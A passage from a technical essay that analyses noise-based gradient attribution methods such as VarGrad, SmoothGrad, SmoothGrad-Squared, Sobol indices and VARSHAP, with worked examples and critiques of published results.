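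But the leading term estimates VarGrad less accurately as SoftPlus gets closer to the ReLU, because the derivatives at x then describe a neighbourhood far smaller than the one the noise reaches. For a single SoftPlus unit with one feature, w = 1, β = 100 and σ = 0.5, the second derivative at the bend is β/4 = 25. The leading term there is 0.25 × 625, or about 156, while the true VarGrad is about 0.24. One standard deviation away from the bend, the leading term is practically zero and the true value is about 0.13.

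Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, found a better way to give the Hessian term a meaning in ReLU networks. They use the Hessian of the blurred score S_σ, which is smooth even when S has kinks. They prove that if S is Lipschitz, as ReLU logits are, then

∂²S_σ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = E[εⱼ gᵢ(x + ε)] / σ²

This is the covariance of the noise in feature j with the slope for feature i, divided by σ². Averaging the Hessians of the noisy copies would give zero, because no copy lands exactly on a kink. The covariance still reflects the kinks, because units tend to switch on with noise in one direction and off with noise in the other. One can estimate the covariance from the same noisy gradients that VarGrad uses.

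The lower bound on VarGrad then carries over to ReLU networks, with the blurred Hessian in place of the averaged one:

VarGradᵢ ≥ σ² Σⱼ (∂²S_σ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

The right side is the part of the slope's variance that a linear function of the noise can predict. For the single ReLU unit, it is wᵢ²φ(t)², where φ is the standard normal density. That is 64% of VarGrad at the kink but only 13% at two standard deviations from it. The upper bound doesn't apply to a ReLU network because it requires a continuous gradient. Applying it anyway would wrongly imply that VarGrad is at most zero.

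Torop and colleagues also compared their blurred Hessian with the SoftPlus approach on a toy problem. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with two inputs to memorise a function whose interaction strength was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. The quadrants meet at the origin, where a symmetric average of the four values is 2.5. The blurred Hessian gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest. The SoftPlus version gave 2.5 only within a narrow range of β. They attribute this to SoftPlus smoothing each unit inside the network separately, which weights the surrounding points unevenly.

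Seo and colleagues take S after softmax, which adds some curvature to each linear piece. The kinks between pieces remain, and derivatives at x still do not capture them.

### Weights that both maps share

So far VarGrad looks like a measure of something quite different from the gradient. Yet there is a whole family of models for which the two give exactly the same ranking. Suppose the score depends on the input only through one weighted sum:

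S(x) = g(w·x)

where g is now any curved function of a single number. Logistic regression has this form when S is the probability. The chain rule gives the gradient for feature i as wᵢ g′(w·x), and so

VarGradᵢ = wᵢ² · Var[g′(w·x + w·ε)]

The variance on the right is the same for every feature. The squared saliency map, wᵢ² · g′(w·x)², is also wᵢ² times a common factor. Unless one of these factors is zero, both maps rank the features by wᵢ². For example, with w = (3, 1, 0), both give values in the ratio 9 : 1 : 0.

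This doesn't contradict the independence result. Adding an arbitrary linear function to g(w·x) breaks the agreement because the new score no longer depends on a single weighted sum. In practice, though, people don't add an unrelated linear function to the output of a trained logistic regression. In this family, the weight wᵢ determines both how steep the score is in feature i and how fast that steepness changes, so we can infer the order of the gradients from the curvature.

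Seo and colleagues reasoned that if VarGrad maps look good and contain no gradient term, then higher-order derivatives may be connected with sensible explanations. But higher derivatives contain the same weights wᵢ as the gradient, so VarGrad could produce a reasonable ranking even if higher derivatives have no special explanatory value.

A neural network has many weighted sums in its first layer. Write W for the matrix of first-layer weights, Wᵢ for the column of weights that leave feature i, and h for the rest of the network, so that S(x) = h(Wx). The gradient for feature i is Wᵢᵀ∇h, a weighted sum of the gradients that arrive at the first layer. The variance of a weighted sum follows from the covariances of its parts:

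VarGradᵢ = Wᵢᵀ Cov(∇h) Wᵢ

The squared saliency value is Wᵢᵀ(∇h∇hᵀ)Wᵢ, so both maps combine the same weights Wᵢ but with different matrices in the middle. A feature whose outgoing weights are all small gets a small value in both maps, and one whose weights are all zero gets zero. With only one first-layer unit, the covariance matrix is a single number and the two maps again agree exactly.

With many units, the agreement depends on which of them the noise switches. For a network with one hidden layer,

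S(x) = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ)

the k-th diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is vₖ² Φ(tₖ)(1 − Φ(tₖ)). A unit that stays on for nearly every noisy copy contributes almost nothing to VarGrad, even if it supplies most of the score. Consider S(x) = 10 ReLU(x₁ + 5) + ReLU(x₂) at x = (1, 0.1), with σ = 0.5. The saliency map is (10, 1). The first unit is twelve standard deviations from its kink, while the second is 0.2 from its own, so VarGrad is approximately (0, 0.24). It reverses the order.

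For image classifiers, the shared first layer also does less to guarantee that the two maps agree than it may seem. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. Away from the borders, and ignoring the effect of filters that skip pixels, every pixel has the same outgoing weights for a given colour channel, connected to different units. The weights therefore can't make one part of the image stand out from another, so any agreement between the maps on where the important pixels are has to come from the later layers, through the two matrices. The algebra allows a trained network to behave more like g(w·x) or more like the two-unit example, so experiments have to determine which it does.

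### Importance or unreliability?

Adebayo and colleagues left open how to interpret a high VarGrad value. Some have since taken it to mean that the feature matters to the model, and others that the feature's gradient shouldn't be trusted.

Hooker and colleagues adopted the first reading when they ranked pixels by VarGrad and removed the highest ones. This ranking beat a random one, which is evidence for that reading, but they acknowledged a "limited theoretical understanding" of what such methods do and left the explanation to future work.

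Another argument for reading VarGrad as importance is that it can detect features whose effect has no consistent direction, which an average of signed slopes can't do. For example, the score S = x₁x₂ depends on both features, but its saliency map at (0, 0) is (0, 0). SmoothGrad is also (0, 0) there, because raising x₁ increases the score as often as it lowers it. VarGrad is (σ², σ²), which correctly picks out both features.

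The counterexample is x₁ in the running example, which gets zero only because its slope is constant. A positive value means that the score depends on the feature somewhere near x, since a feature with no effect on the score has a zero gradient at every copy. A value of zero can mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that its effect is linear. Among features with positive values, the order reflects how much their slopes vary, which may not match how much the features matter.

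The unreliability reading has firmer support, since VarGrad determines SmoothGrad's sampling error. Written in terms of VarGrad, the standard error for feature i is

√(VarGradᵢ / n)

In the running example with 50 copies, SmoothGrad gives x₂ a value of 2 with a standard error of about 0.14. Its value for x₁ has no sampling error, so VarGrad's zero is correct as a measure of error, though misleading as a measure of importance. For x⁴/4 at x = 1, the SmoothGrad value is 1.75 with a standard error of 0.31. For |x| at x = 0.1, it is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.14, so a 50-copy map could easily get the sign wrong. Reducing that standard error to a tenth of the SmoothGrad value would take about 3,900 copies.

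A user who has already computed SmoothGrad can get these error bars with little extra computation, because VarGrad uses the same gradients. The error bars should be compared with the size of the SmoothGrad value, since a large VarGrad matters little when the mean is much larger.

Sampling error disappears as n grows, while VarGrad settles at a fixed value. What it still measures then is how badly a single slope describes the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad lists the slopes w of the best linear fit to the score under noise. The error of that fit is S(x + ε) − b − w·ε, and the gradient of the error at a noisy copy is the copy's gradient minus w. Applying the Poincaré inequality to the error gives

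variance of the linear fit's error ≤ σ² Σᵢ VarGradᵢ

This version also holds for ReLU networks, by a standard limiting argument, because the score itself has no jumps. In the running example, the variance of the fit's error is 0.125 and the bound is 0.25. If every VarGrad value is small enough, the SmoothGrad map describes the score in the neighbourhood almost completely. Large values suggest that the description may be incomplete, but they don't prove it, because the bound can be loose.

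The software documentation for Xplique's *VarGrad* shows the confusion between the two readings. It says the method has a "smoothing effect" that reduces visual noise and so improves explanations, and it calls the output "smoothed gradients". But the formula it gives is a variance, so the description fits SmoothGrad instead.

The description of *VarGrad* in Interpreto, a library for explaining text models, is closer to the mathematics. Its developers describe high values as signs of a volatile gradient and suggest that explanations there may be less reliable. Yet the library returns these values as attribution scores for words, in the same form as its measures of importance. By default, it also multiplies the gradients by the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, so a word's score depends on its embedding as well as on how much its gradient varies.

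Interpreto also cites the wrong source for VarGrad. It cites a 2020 paper by Richter and colleagues on variational inference, a technique for approximating probability distributions. The VarGrad in that paper estimates gradients for training and shares only its name with the attribution method.

In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey correctly write that VarGrad highlights features whose gradient is locally unstable. They also say that both methods estimate the gradient of a smoothed model and so inherit that model's formal properties, but this is false for VarGrad. Even for a linear score w·x, the smoothed model's gradient is w, while VarGrad is zero.

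Nor is VarGrad the gradient of some other, less obvious function. Let S = x₁²x₂. Its VarGrad map is

(4σ²(x₁² + x₂² + σ²), 4σ²x₁² + 2σ⁴)

The two mixed rates of change, which would be equal for a gradient, are 8σ²x₂ and 8σ²x₁. They differ whenever x₁ and x₂ do.

Some of the properties they list do hold for VarGrad, but for a different reason. Two networks that compute the same function get the same VarGrad map because their gradients agree at every noisy copy, and a feature that the function ignores gets zero. Additivity does not hold, because VarGrad is not linear in the score as the gradient is. Doubling a score multiplies its VarGrad map by four, and the map for a sum of two scores includes the covariances between their gradients as well as the two separate maps. The maps of separate class scores are therefore not enough to work out the map for a combination of them.

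## Variance of the gradient and variance of the output

Attribution methods called "variance-based" measure different things. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input. Other methods measure how much the class score varies and divide that variance among the features. In the running example, S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂², x₁ causes almost half of the variation in the score but none of the variation in the gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared is mathematically related to both variances.

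### The slope that squaring keeps

The identity that ties the three gradient statistics together can be rearranged as

SmoothGrad-Squaredᵢ = (SmoothGradᵢ)² + VarGradᵢ

If we write each gradient as the mean plus a deviation, square it and average over the copies, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The identity therefore holds exactly for any number of copies and any kind of noise.

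SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the slope that VarGrad discards. In the running example, replacing 2x₁ with 200x₁ leaves VarGrad unchanged but raises the SmoothGrad-Squared value of x₁ from 4 to 40,000. The claim that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, even if correct, therefore doesn't extend to SmoothGrad-Squared.

The two maps can still look alike. If a feature's gradient has a standard deviation three times its mean, VarGrad is 90% of SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues suggested that the two methods did about equally well in their tests because, for many images, the mean gradient appears to be much smaller than the mean squared gradient. They gave no figures, and the mean squared gradient should be compared with the square of the mean gradient, since a gradient and a squared gradient have different units. For example, a constant gradient of 100 is much smaller than its square, 10,000,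 but its VarGrad is zero.

If the mean gradients are as small as claimed, sampling error is a problem for SmoothGrad. The tests used 15 noisy copies of each input, so the standard error of a SmoothGrad value was about 26% of the gradient's standard deviation. For a pixel whose mean gradient is only a tenth of that standard deviation, the value is mostly sampling error. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad did so much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared in the same tests, but this can't be checked without the means and variances.

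### Dividing the score's variance among the features

Suppose we know the noise in every feature except feature i. The score can still vary, because εᵢ is unknown. Averaging this leftover variance over the noise in the other features gives the output variance of feature i:

Vᵢ = E[Var(S(x + ε) | the noise in all other features)]

The total Sobol index of feature i is Vᵢ divided by the variance of the score, Var[S(x + ε)]. It is the share of that variance that remains, on average, when every feature except i is fixed.

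The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that is removed, on average, when we learn feature i alone. It differs from the total index when features interact. For S = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), learning ε₁ alone doesn't change the expected score, and the same is true of ε₂, so both first-order indices are zero. But knowing ε₂ also leaves the variance unchanged on average, and all of that variance comes from ε₁, so the total index of x₁ is 1. The total index of x₂ is 1 for the same reason. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because the variance from an interaction is counted in full for every feature involved.

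Output variance can be computed without gradients. For the decision tree with a single split, all three gradient statistics are zero, but the variance of the score at x = 0 is 0.25.

The drawback is that the usual estimators change one feature at a time, so the number of model evaluations grows with the number of features. With 32 base samples, a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph would take about 4.8 million evaluations.

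### A bound from squared gradients

Engineers who study large simulations had the same problem with cost, and their solution was a quantity identical to SmoothGrad-Squared. They call the mean squared derivative of a model's output a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. "Global" means that the inputs range over all their plausible values, whereas attribution adds noise around one input, but the mathematics is the same. In their survey of the field, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, credit Sobol and Kucherenko with proving the central result for normally distributed inputs, which those two published in 2009:

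Vᵢ ≤ σ² · SmoothGrad-Squaredᵢ

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give a short proof. With all features except i fixed, the score is a function of one variable. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, its variance is at most σ² times its mean squared slope. Averaging both sides over the other features gives the result. The proof allows kinks in the score but not jumps, so it covers ReLU networks but not the decision tree.

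The repaired series for VarGrad shows why the inequality holds, if we apply it to the score instead of the gradient. For one feature and a smooth score,

Var[S(x + ε)] = Σₖ (σ²ᵏ/k!) · (E[S⁽ᵏ⁾(x + ε)])²

σ² · E[S′(x + ε)²] = Σₖ k · (σ²ᵏ/k!) · (E[S⁽ᵏ⁾(x + ε)])²

Both sums start at k = 1 and have the same terms, except that the second multiplies the k-th term by k. They are equal only if every term after the first is zero, so the score must be linear. With several features, the score only needs to be linear in feature i when the others are fixed, as in x₁x₂.

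Keeping only the first term gives a lower bound, σ² times the squared SmoothGrad value. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove it for any number of normal inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that the proof works only for inputs with mean zero, which added noise always has. Together with the identity, the two bounds give

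σ² (SmoothGradᵢ)² ≤ Vᵢ ≤ σ² (SmoothGradᵢ)² + σ² VarGradᵢ

VarGrad determines the maximum amount by which the output variance can exceed the part that the average slope accounts for. The actual excess depends on the shape of the score. It equals the maximum for an interaction like x₁x₂, half the maximum for a square like x₂², and less than half for higher powers of a single feature. For a single ReLU unit, S(x) = max(x, 0), at its kink with σ = 0.5, the output variance is 0.085, between a lower bound of 0.063 and an upper bound of 0.125.

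For image classifiers, if the mean gradients are as small as Hooker and colleagues suspected, the lower bound is close to zero and the upper bound is almost entirely VarGrad. We can then infer little about a pixel's output variance from the gradient statistics, except that it doesn't exceed the upper bound.

The bound is still useful for ruling out features. Roustant and colleagues suggest dismissing a feature if its upper bound is below, for example, 5% of the score's variance. For an image, the same 50 gradients are enough to estimate the bound for every pixel, whereas estimating the indices themselves takes millions of evaluations. But in a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that with fewer than 30 samples, the estimated bounds could fall below the true indices. Hooker and colleagues used only 15.

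A high value is much weaker evidence. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly non-linear models, ranking features by mean squared derivative can give a very different order from ranking them by total Sobol index. The rippled line from the discussion of SmoothGrad shows how badly this can go. Let

S(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

with σ = 0.5. The second feature can never move the score by more than 0.01 from its middle value, and its output variance is 0.00005, against 0.0625 for x₁. But its gradient, cos(100x₂), swings between −1 and 1. SmoothGrad-Squared is (0.25, 0.5) and VarGrad is (0, 0.5), so both put x₂ first. SmoothGrad gives (0.5, 0), because the swings cancel.

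SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, which preserves the fluctuation that SmoothGrad removes. If a network's gradients fluctuate across the noisy inputs, a bright spot on a SmoothGrad-Squared map may mark a pixel with almost no effect on the score.

### The running example in full

For S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² at x = (1, 1, 1) with σ = 0.5, the exact values are:

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
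|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Output variance | 1 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Poincaré upper bound | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |

The score is linear in x₁, so the output variance, 2² × 0.25 = 1, equals the bound. VarGrad is the only row with a value of zero for x₁.

For x₂, noise changes the score by 2ε₂ + ε₂². The linear term contributes 4σ² = 1 to the output variance, and the squared term contributes 2σ⁴ = 0.125. The bound counts the squared term's contribution twice, for a total of 1.25. SmoothGrad gives x₁ and x₂ equal attributions, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives x₂ a 25% larger attribution than x₁, and output variance gives it a 12.5% larger one.

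That order conflicts with removal, which ranks x₁ first. Removal only lowers a feature, but noise also raises it, so output variance reflects changes in both directions. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the score, whereas raising x₁ by the same amount adds 2.

x₃ is correctly zero in all five rows. The features don't interact, so their output variances add up to the score's variance, 2.125, and the total Sobol indices are 47%, 53% and 0%.

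### Sobol indices with masks

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, turned total Sobol indices into an attribution method for images. They reduce the cost by dividing the image into an 11 by 11 grid and attributing importance to its 121 regions instead of to pixels. They also replace the Gaussian noise with random masks. A mask assigns each region an independent number M between 0 and 1, and the region's pixels become

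M · (original value) + (1 − M) · (baseline value)

where the baseline is, for example, black. At M = 1 the region is intact and at M = 0 it is gone.

To estimate a region's index, the method takes pairs of masks that differ only in that region's number and computes the squared difference between their scores. Half the average squared difference equals the output variance from changing that number alone, because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is twice its variance. Dividing by the score's variance over all masks gives the index. With 32 base samples, a map requires 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 evaluations of the network. The method uses no gradients, so it also works on a model that can be queried only over the internet.

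The masks change what the index measures, because Gaussian noise is centred on the input, while uniform mask values average 0.5 and so produce images that are on average half erased. In the running example, with a baseline of zero, the method gives x₁ an index of 79% and x₂ an index of 21%. This reverses the ranking under Gaussian noise and matches the ranking from removal.

Fel and colleagues ran the Deletion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The test greys out pixels in order of importance, without retraining the network, and records how quickly the class score falls. Lower numbers are better. One of the methods they compared, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

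| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol method | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Saliency map | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The abstract claims that the Sobol method surpasses the best methods with access to a network's internals. On this test, it did so only for ResNet50V2, by 0.002. SmoothGrad did better on the other three networks. The results support the narrower claim that the Sobol method beat the other methods that work from scores alone.

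Output variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the score gets as much variance as one that raises it equally strongly. This caused problems on photographs with several objects. Fel and colleagues also tried a signed variant in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. The variant multiplies each index by +1 if covering the region lowers the score and by −1 if covering it raises the score. It did better in three of four combinations of dataset and network. The researchers suspect that masking another object can change the score more than masking the object in question.

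A further experiment, on film reviews, shows how much the masks matter. Each mask deletes whole words, about half of them by default. On the language model BERT, the better of the two Sobol variants scored 0.598, where lower is again better. Occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, scored 0.531. When Fel and colleagues changed the threshold so that masks deleted only about 5% of the words, the Sobol method scored 0.527.

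### VARSHAP and the case for variance

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) returns to Gaussian noise centred on the input, with a separate noise level for each feature. It starts with noise in every feature, then fixes the features at their actual values one at a time and records how far the score's variance falls at each step. The fall credited to a feature depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. This average is the feature's Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payout among players. The Shapley values add up to the score's total variance.

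For a linear score, feature i gets wᵢ² times the variance of its noise. For any score without interactions, VARSHAP equals output variance, so with the same noise it gives (1, 1.125, 0) in the running example. (The paper's main formula reverses the subtraction, which makes all of these values negative, but the appendix has it right.) When features interact, VARSHAP divides the credit among them instead of giving each the full amount. For x₁x₂ at (0, 0), each feature gets half of the variance.

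Unlike output variance, a VARSHAP value can be negative. One example is the score S = (1 − x₁²)x₂ at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5. The slope for x₂ is largest at x₁ = 0, so fixing x₁ there makes the score less predictable, raising its variance from 0.17 to 0.25. VARSHAP therefore gives x₁ a value of −0.04, even though x₁ affects the score and has an output variance of 0.03.

Gajewski and colleagues argue that variance is the only suitable measure of local importance. They first require that adding a constant to every score should not change the measure, and infer that it must have the form E[d(score − mean score)] for some function d. They then require that d(0) = 0, that positive and negative deviations count equally, and that the measure for a sum of independent contributions is the sum of their measures. Up to scale, the only continuous function that meets these conditions is d(x) = x², which makes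 the measure the variance.

The second half of this argument is sound, but the first half has a gap. If adding a constant doesn't change a measure, the measure can depend only on deviations from the mean, but it needn't be an average of some function of them. The fourth cumulant, E[Y⁴] − 3(E[Y²])² for a deviation Y, is also unaffected by constants, zero when nothing varies, unchanged when Y changes sign, and additive for independent contributions. So the axioms single out variance only among measures that are such averages. The requirement that sign not matter is also debatable, because someone asking why a model chose a class may well want to know which features counted against it.

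Their first experiment makes a good case for local noise. They simulated three groups of patients and changed the rule that produced the outcome for one group, far from the patient whose prediction they were explaining. That patient's explanation changed under SHAP, a Shapley-based method that fills in unknown features from the whole dataset, but stayed nearly the same under VARSHAP and LIME.

The second experiment used the function |x₁ + x₂| with an irrelevant third feature, x₃. VARSHAP gave x₃ almost no attribution, but LIME gave it a substantial amount. Gajewski and colleagues blame LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. That can't be the whole explanation, because under independent noise the function's output has no correlation with x₃, so the slope of a linear fit would approach zero as the number of samples grew. Sampling error seems a more likely cause.

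They also compared VARSHAP with LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data. Averaged over 12 metrics, VARSHAP ranked first, at 3.39, against 3.74 for the better version of KernelSHAP and at least 5.51 for LIME. But it did not come first on any of the six metrics that measure whether the features it picks out affect the model's output. Its lead came from metrics of stability and conciseness, on which a map can score well without being accurate. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

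## What the noise distribution puts into the map

If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every feature, it cannot bias the map toward any one feature, so any such bias must come from the model. This is an argument against the charge that noise-based maps show only noise.

Suppose that around x the score responds to features i and j in the same way, so that swapping their noise values never changes S(x + ε). The swap exchanges the two features' gradients. The swapped noise values are as likely as the originals, so the gradients of i and j have the same distribution, and therefore the same mean, mean square and variance. Their output variances are equal for the same reason. A constant model has a zero gradient at every noisy copy of x, so all of its maps are blank whatever the noise.

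The condition depends on the input as well as the function. The score x₁² + x₂² is symmetric in its two features, but at x = (1, 3) its slopes are 2 and 6, and a map should show that difference.

The argument assumes very many copies, and it rules out only a bias towards particular features. Noise with the same distribution for every feature can still determine which differences between features affect the map. Let S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂³/3 at x = (1, 1). The slopes are 2 and x₂², so SmoothGrad gives (2, 1 + σ²). Therefore x₁ ranks first if σ is below 1, and x₂ ranks first if σ is above 1.

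### Unequal noise

The reply fails once features get different amounts of noise. In the running example, S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² at (1, 1, 1), every feature had a noise level of 0.5. Doubling it for x₂ alone gives:

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ at σ₂ = 0.5 | x₂ at σ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Output variance | 1 | 1.125 | 6 |

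The output variance of x₂ is 4σ₂² + 2σ₂⁴, so raising σ₂ increases its share of the score's total variance from 53% to 86% with no change in the model or the input. SmoothGrad stays the same only because the average slope of a square doesn't depend on σ. For a linear score, the output variance of feature i is wᵢ²σᵢ², so someone who controls the noise levels can produce any ranking of the features with nonzero weights.

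If features interact, adding noise to one can raise the attribution of another. For S = x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is x₂, so VarGrad is (σ₂², σ₁²), and adding noise to x₂ makes x₁ look more important.

Few people would choose unequal noise deliberately, but it happens by accident when features have different units. Suppose a lender's model has the logit

S = 0.05 × age + 0.0001 × income

with age in years and income in dollars. Captum's default noise level of 1.0 then means one year and one dollar. The output variances are 0.0025 and 0.00000001, so age appears to matter 250,000 times as much as income. If the same data record income in thousands of dollars, the weight becomes 0.1, the output variance becomes 0.01, and income comes first. The two versions of the model make identical predictions.

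The usual solution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before adding noise. If the standard deviations are 15 years for age and 30,000 dollars for income, a change of one standard deviation moves the logit by 0.75 for age and 3 for income, so noise in income produces 16 times as much output variance as noise in age. Scaling the noise without rescaling the features would correct the output variance but not SmoothGrad, whose values for a linear score are the raw weights at any noise level. The standard deviation is itself a choice of scale, and a few very large incomes can inflate it. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1, even well-scaled noise produces values such as 0.3 that no applicant has.

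Pixels largely avoid this problem because they share one scale.

### The shape of the noise

The blurring identity, by which SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred score, doesn't require Gaussian noise. Let p be any smooth noise density that falls to zero fast enough. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the class score to the density:

E[∇S(x + ε)] = ∫ ∇S(x + e) p(e) de = −∫ S(x + e) ∇p(e) de

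Since ∇p = p ∇log p, this equals

E[∇S(x + ε)] = −E[S(x + ε) ∇log p(ε)]

The factor ∇log p, which statisticians call the score function, determines the weight of each copy's class score. For Gaussian noise, −∇log p(ε) is ε/σ², which gives Stein's identity again, and each copy's weight is proportional to how far the noise moved the feature. For Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, the weight is sign(ε)/b, where b is the scale of the distribution. Every copy's weight then has the same size, and the direction of the noise determines its sign.

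Uniform noise between −a and a has a flat density, so ∇log p is zero everywhere inside the interval and the whole contribution comes from its ends. For one feature,

(1/2a) ∫ S′(x + e) de = [S(x + a) − S(x − a)] / 2a

where the integral runs from −a to a. This is a finite difference, the average slope between two points. With many features the noise fills a box around x, and SmoothGrad for feature i is the mean score on one face of the box minus the mean score on the opposite face, divided by the width 2a. However much the score fluctuates between the two faces, the map doesn't change.

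The shape of the noise distribution can change the result considerably. For S(x) = |x| at x = 0.1, with the noise's standard deviation fixed at 0.5, SmoothGrad is 0.12 under uniform noise, 0.16 under Gaussian noise and 0.25 under Laplace noise. A second feature with a constant slope of 0.2 would therefore rank first under Gaussian noise and second under Laplace noise, even though both features receive the same noise in each case. Output variance also depends on the shape. In the running example, x₁ keeps its value of 1, while x₂ gets 1.05 under uniform noise, 1.125 under Gaussian noise and 1.31 under Laplace noise.

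*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* describes the shape of the noise as a kernel, the function with which the method blurs the model. Its main theorem shows that the noise need not be drawn from the kernel itself. One can draw it from any suitable density p and multiply each gradient by the ratio of the kernel to p. The kernel then determines the limit of the map, and p affects only how fast the average approaches it. Ordinary SmoothGrad uses the same function for both. This freedom has little practical use for images. With 150,528 features, drawing Gaussian noise 1% wider than the kernel would multiply the number of noisy copies needed by a factor in the trillions, because a few copies would get nearly all the weight.

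The paper compares five kernels, which it calls Gaussian, Poisson, Hyperbolic, Sigmoid and Rect. Rect is uniform noise, and Poisson is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Under Cauchy noise the average gradient of a linear score exists, but the blurred score doesn't. The tests for consistency and invariance used small networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and those for localisation and sparseness used three ImageNet classifiers. For SmoothGrad the results were:

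| Kernel | Consistency (lower is better) | Invariance (higher) | Localisation (higher) | Sparseness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0323 | 0.592 | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| Poisson (Cauchy) | 0.0303 | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0321 | 0.597 | 0.692 | 0.520 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0324 | 0.592 | 0.692 | 0.520 |
| Rect (uniform) | 0.0321 | 0.597 | 0.693 | 0.518 |
| No smoothing | 0.0281 | 0.502 | 0.641 | 0.559 |

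The Hyperbolic and Sigmoid formulas in the table provide an accidental control because both describe the logistic distribution, at different scales. The paper's rule for the scale puts a fixed share of the noise within a fixed distance, which should make the two identical. Yet their invariance scores differ by 0.0045, almost as much as the full range of 0.0051 across all five kernels. The invariance test therefore can't be used to distinguish the kernels. On the other metrics, only the Cauchy stands out, with better consistency but worse localisation and sparseness. Shape can reverse a ranking near a kink, but it made little difference to these averages among distributions with moderate tails.

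### How wide to blur

The width of the noise matters more. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) study the trade-off between stability and fidelity as the width increases. Stability is how similar the maps of the same image are across networks trained on different samples of data. Fidelity is how close the smoothed map is to the plain gradient, not to the reasons for the model's decision.

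Their theory gives an upper bound on the stability error that shrinks as σ grows, and one on the fidelity error that grows in proportion to σ√d. The fidelity error itself can stay at zero, as it does in the running example. A fidelity bound of this form requires smooth activations. For |x|, which two ReLUs can compute, the plain and smoothed gradients differ by almost 1 just beside the kink, however small σ is.

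The experiments compared pairs of networks trained on separate parts of the same dataset. The pairs were ResNet34 networks on CIFAR10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, with 500,000 images for each ImageNet network in the main comparison. As σ rose, the two networks' maps got steadily closer to each other and moved further from the plain gradient. In a further test with ten networks, the maps also varied less between networks as σ rose to 30% of the input range.

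A falling distance between two networks' maps is weak evidence that the maps agree, however, because blurring can also shrink their values. Ye and Farnia's theory for SmoothGrad rescales the inputs so that the score stays bounded. Stein's identity then implies that every value in the map approaches zero as σ grows, so the two maps become close whatever the networks learned.

Their other two measures are less open to this objection. SSIM compares the visual structure of two images, with 1 for identical images. The second measure takes the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either set. These are the averages for 512 test images, with σ at 15% of the input range and 100 copies:

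| Networks compared | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 overlap, plain | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
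| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most rows. In the first row, the number of shared pixels rose from about 57 of the 500 to about 109, compared with about 5 expected by chance. So smoothing brings out something separately trained networks have in common, though nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differ.

Their similarity could come from learned information about the object or from a sensitivity to edges that any convolutional network would have. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 on both measures. The comparison has no untrained network as a control, and Ye and Farnia leave the effect of σ on randomisation tests to future work.

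Ye and Farnia define SmoothGrad as the mean gradient, but they computed their maps with the PAIR library, which squares the gradients by default. Their account of the implementation doesn't mention that setting, so their numbers may describe the mean of the squared gradients instead.

One recommendation is to choose σ according to the purpose. Someone debugging a misclassification needs a map that is faithful to that particular network, while a scientist who wants to learn about the data from the network needs a map that would stay much the same if the network were retrained. The advice is sensible, but neither of them can tell from it which σ to use.

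### Few copies

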